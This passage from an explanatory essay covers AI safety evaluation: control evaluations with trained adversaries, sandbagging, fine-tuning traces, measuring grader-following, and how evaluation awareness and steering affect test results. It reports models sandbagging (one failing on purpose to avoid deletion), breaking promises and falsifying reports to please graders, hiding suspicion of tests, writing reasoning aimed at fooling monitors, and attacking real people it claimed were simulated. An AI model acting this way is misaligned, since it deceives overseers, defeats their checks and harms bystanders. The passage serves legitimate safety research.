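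The red team can limit what the adversary learns by training it on tasks unlike those in the test. But the real model might hold back only on the kind of task in the test, as Oak did in the auditing game, and training on other tasks would leave that habit in place. The team could address this by building two adversaries, one trained on tasks close to the test and one on more distant tasks. If the safeguards stop both, the team doesn't need to decide which is more like the real model.

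### Telling teaching from eliciting

If the safeguards stop only one of the adversaries, the team needs to know how much of the other's skill came from the training. The number of examples it took is one clue, particularly if they have little in common with the test. The team can also give the same training to a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the skill, and compare the gains:

$$E = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

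Here $A$ is the score of the model under test and $B$ is the score of the weaker model. In this invented example, a model's score is how often it completes a step that an attack would require.

| Training examples | Model under test | Weaker model | Difference in gains, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | |
| 20 | 30% | 3% | 26 points |
| 2,000 | 42% | 36% | 5 points |

The weaker model learned almost nothing from 20 examples, so most of the 28-point gain in the model under test probably came from ability it already had. After 2,000 examples, the weaker model had gained nearly as much as the model under test. If each score comes from 200 trials, the standard error of $E$ at 2,000 examples is about 5 points, as large as the difference between the two gains. The team can't tell from the last row alone how much of the 42% came from ability the model had before training.

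The comparison is biased because a more capable model also learns faster. Some of the 26 points could reflect skill that the model under test learned from 20 examples and the weaker model could not. A better comparison would use a model of similar general ability that lacks only this skill, but developers seldom have one. A large $E$ also doesn't mean the model was hiding anything, since honest models in the auditing game improved after training too.

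### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Researchers usually build model organisms by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, and this changes more than the intended behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues examined 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original on the opening tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

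$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

The index $i$ stands for the text and $j$ for the token's position. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when the researchers translated the average difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position related to the subject of the training, depending on the model.

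They then gave these results to a language model that could also send five prompts to each organism and its original. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for a language model that had 50 prompts but no activation data. The first model also identified a preference for cats in an organism trained only on lists of numbers.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, but some models then learned the intended false facts less well.

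A detector that works on model organisms may be responding to their narrow training rather than to the sandbagging. It might then miss a real schemer, whose training was long and varied. Researchers could test for this by giving a harmless model equally narrow training and checking whether the detector flags it too. The deception probes in the auditing game did flag harmless models that had been trained to have quirks.

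The traces could also distort a control evaluation if one of the safeguards reads the model's activations. Suppose such a monitor catches 90% of the adversary's attacks, but catches half of these only because of the traces. It would catch 45% of the same attacks by a schemer without the traces, so 55% would get through instead of 10%. The adversary would then be too weak a substitute, even though it attacked as skilfully as the real model. Mixing unrelated text into the adversary's training should reduce this problem, provided the adversary still learns to attack.

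### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to find out why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models that do what they believe their grader rewards, even when their developers want something else. Such a model acts just like a well-intentioned one when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed.

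Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of Python code while users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not learn how to respond by imitating examples.

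Let $p$ be how often a copy uses a given style after reading that the grader wants it and the users or developers don't, and let $q$ be how often the other copy uses the same style. The measure of grader-following compares the logarithms of the odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed documents about both parties because, in early trials with documents about only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted what that party wanted.

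They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the balance between the other parties changed much less.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

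| Broken promises | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The switch in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

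A worst-case test would not reveal this difference. A red team could presumably train either version to break its promises, and if the two versions were equally skilled, the safeguards would face much the same adversary. The developer would not learn that the late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted, so it might stop being honest when it thought nobody was grading.

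The design also partly addresses Hubinger's objection that good behaviour after fine-tuning may come from the fine-tuning itself. Both copies go through nearly the same training, so many side effects cancel out in the comparison. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues still have to assume that no other side effect accounts for the difference between the copies, and they did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

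They also tested the method on three model organisms, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each organism was trained to please, although the one trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The results were clearer for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the first cheating model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original model. The second shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

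The evidence that grader-following grows comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model would be hard to interpret. They also left out unrelated text to make the beliefs more likely to influence behaviour, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend including it to avoid traces. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief.

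A strong tendency to follow the grader doesn't prove that a model is scheming. The model might seek reward for its own sake or seek approval to protect some other aim, and the method doesn't distinguish these motives. The method also puts no limit on the harm the model could do.

### How often models suspect a test

Evidence about a model's inclinations is harder to trust if the model knows when it is being tested. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure by this measure was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and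 32% for Opus 5.

Models may also mention their suspicions less often. When AISI tested the older Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to *Evaluation Awareness* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic later accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests that this may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

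How much the suspicion changes what models do is less clear. Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

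Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured.

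The uncertainty matters most when a model passes. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model never suspected a test, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the limit for such situations rises to about 7%. An evaluator who relied on the model's own statements to find those 40 runs might include many in which it suspected a test but didn't say so. cheema therefore wants Anthropic to report how often the model is aware of being tested and also the size and direction of that awareness's effect on behaviour.

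### Steering against the suspicion

Developers with access to a model's activations can try to reduce its suspicion that it is being tested, for example by subtracting a steering vector that separates its activations in tests from those in ordinary use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic steered its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then voiced less suspicion and showed misaligned behaviour more often. Steering later made some kinds of misaligned behaviour more common in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview too. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model did not voice.

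If bad behaviour rises after steering, that is a reason to distrust the unsteered result, but it doesn't measure how often the model would behave badly in deployment. Safety tests also differ from ordinary use in other ways, such as containing more moral dilemmas, so the steering vector $v$ may represent some of the model's caution. Subtracting it could then create bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Steering with random vectors of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that subtracting $v$ made the model less cautious.

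If behaviour doesn't change, the steering may have failed. The model might stop mentioning the test while other layers still represent it. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model that no longer represents "this is a test" might still guess what the developer wants to see, and such guesses had the larger effect in their experiment. To check whether steering makes a model act as it would in deployment, the developer needs evidence from deployment, which the steering was meant to replace.

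### When evidence about the real model should count

Redwood Research would relax the test if a developer could show that sandbagging was unlikely. The red team could then prompt a helpful-only model and skip the fine-tuning on dangerous tasks. The developer might show that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do.

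This evidence has become less convincing. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Cedar, in the auditing game, made the same kinds of mistake as a weaker model, so its pattern of scores would not have exposed it. Trends in scores also help little when honest models improve unevenly.

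The best argument for keeping the worst-case standard is that a competent schemer would produce much the same record as an honest model. Let $S$ mean that the model is scheming and $E$ that it passes a test. Then

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}.$$

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is scheming, and an honest model would pass the test 99% of the time. If a schemer would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming only to 4.6%. If the test is realistic enough that a schemer would pass just 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 1%. A pass is valuable evidence only in the realistic case, and the developer has to estimate how a schemer would behave to know which case applies.

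But the worst-case standard also requires judgements about the real model. Someone has to decide whether the adversary is strong enough and how much of its skill came from the training. Ignoring good evidence about the real model would not make those judgements more reliable, and could keep a useful model out of service because of an attack it can't carry out.

The most realistic evidence comes from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking conversations from a recent deployment, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. The model has less reason to suspect a test, and the conversations represent ordinary use better than invented ones. But as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see these private conversations, so they would have to rely on the developer's account of much of the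 result.

Ordinary conversations also contain few chances to cause a catastrophe. A developer would need to see about 30,000 good opportunities pass without an attack to rule out, with 95% confidence, a model that attacks at one in 10,000 of them. Millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would not count, because they offer no such opportunity.

Monitoring after release has a similar weakness. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. This is less reassuring because Anthropic also reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

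Bad behaviour in tests deserves more weight than good behaviour. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

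Evidence about the real model's skill is a safer reason to relax the standard than evidence about its intentions. Suppose the safeguards in the invented comparison stop the adversary trained on 20 examples but not the one trained on 2,000, and the weaker model also gets past them after 2,000 examples. The second adversary's success then probably depends on skill that the training supplied. A developer could reasonably deploy the real model with those safeguards if it left a margin for what the 20 examples might have missed. The developer would need to repeat the comparison whenever the model, its tools or its memory changed, because the model might acquire the missing skill in use. If a single success would be catastrophic, the safeguards should still have to stop the adversary trained on 2,000 examples.
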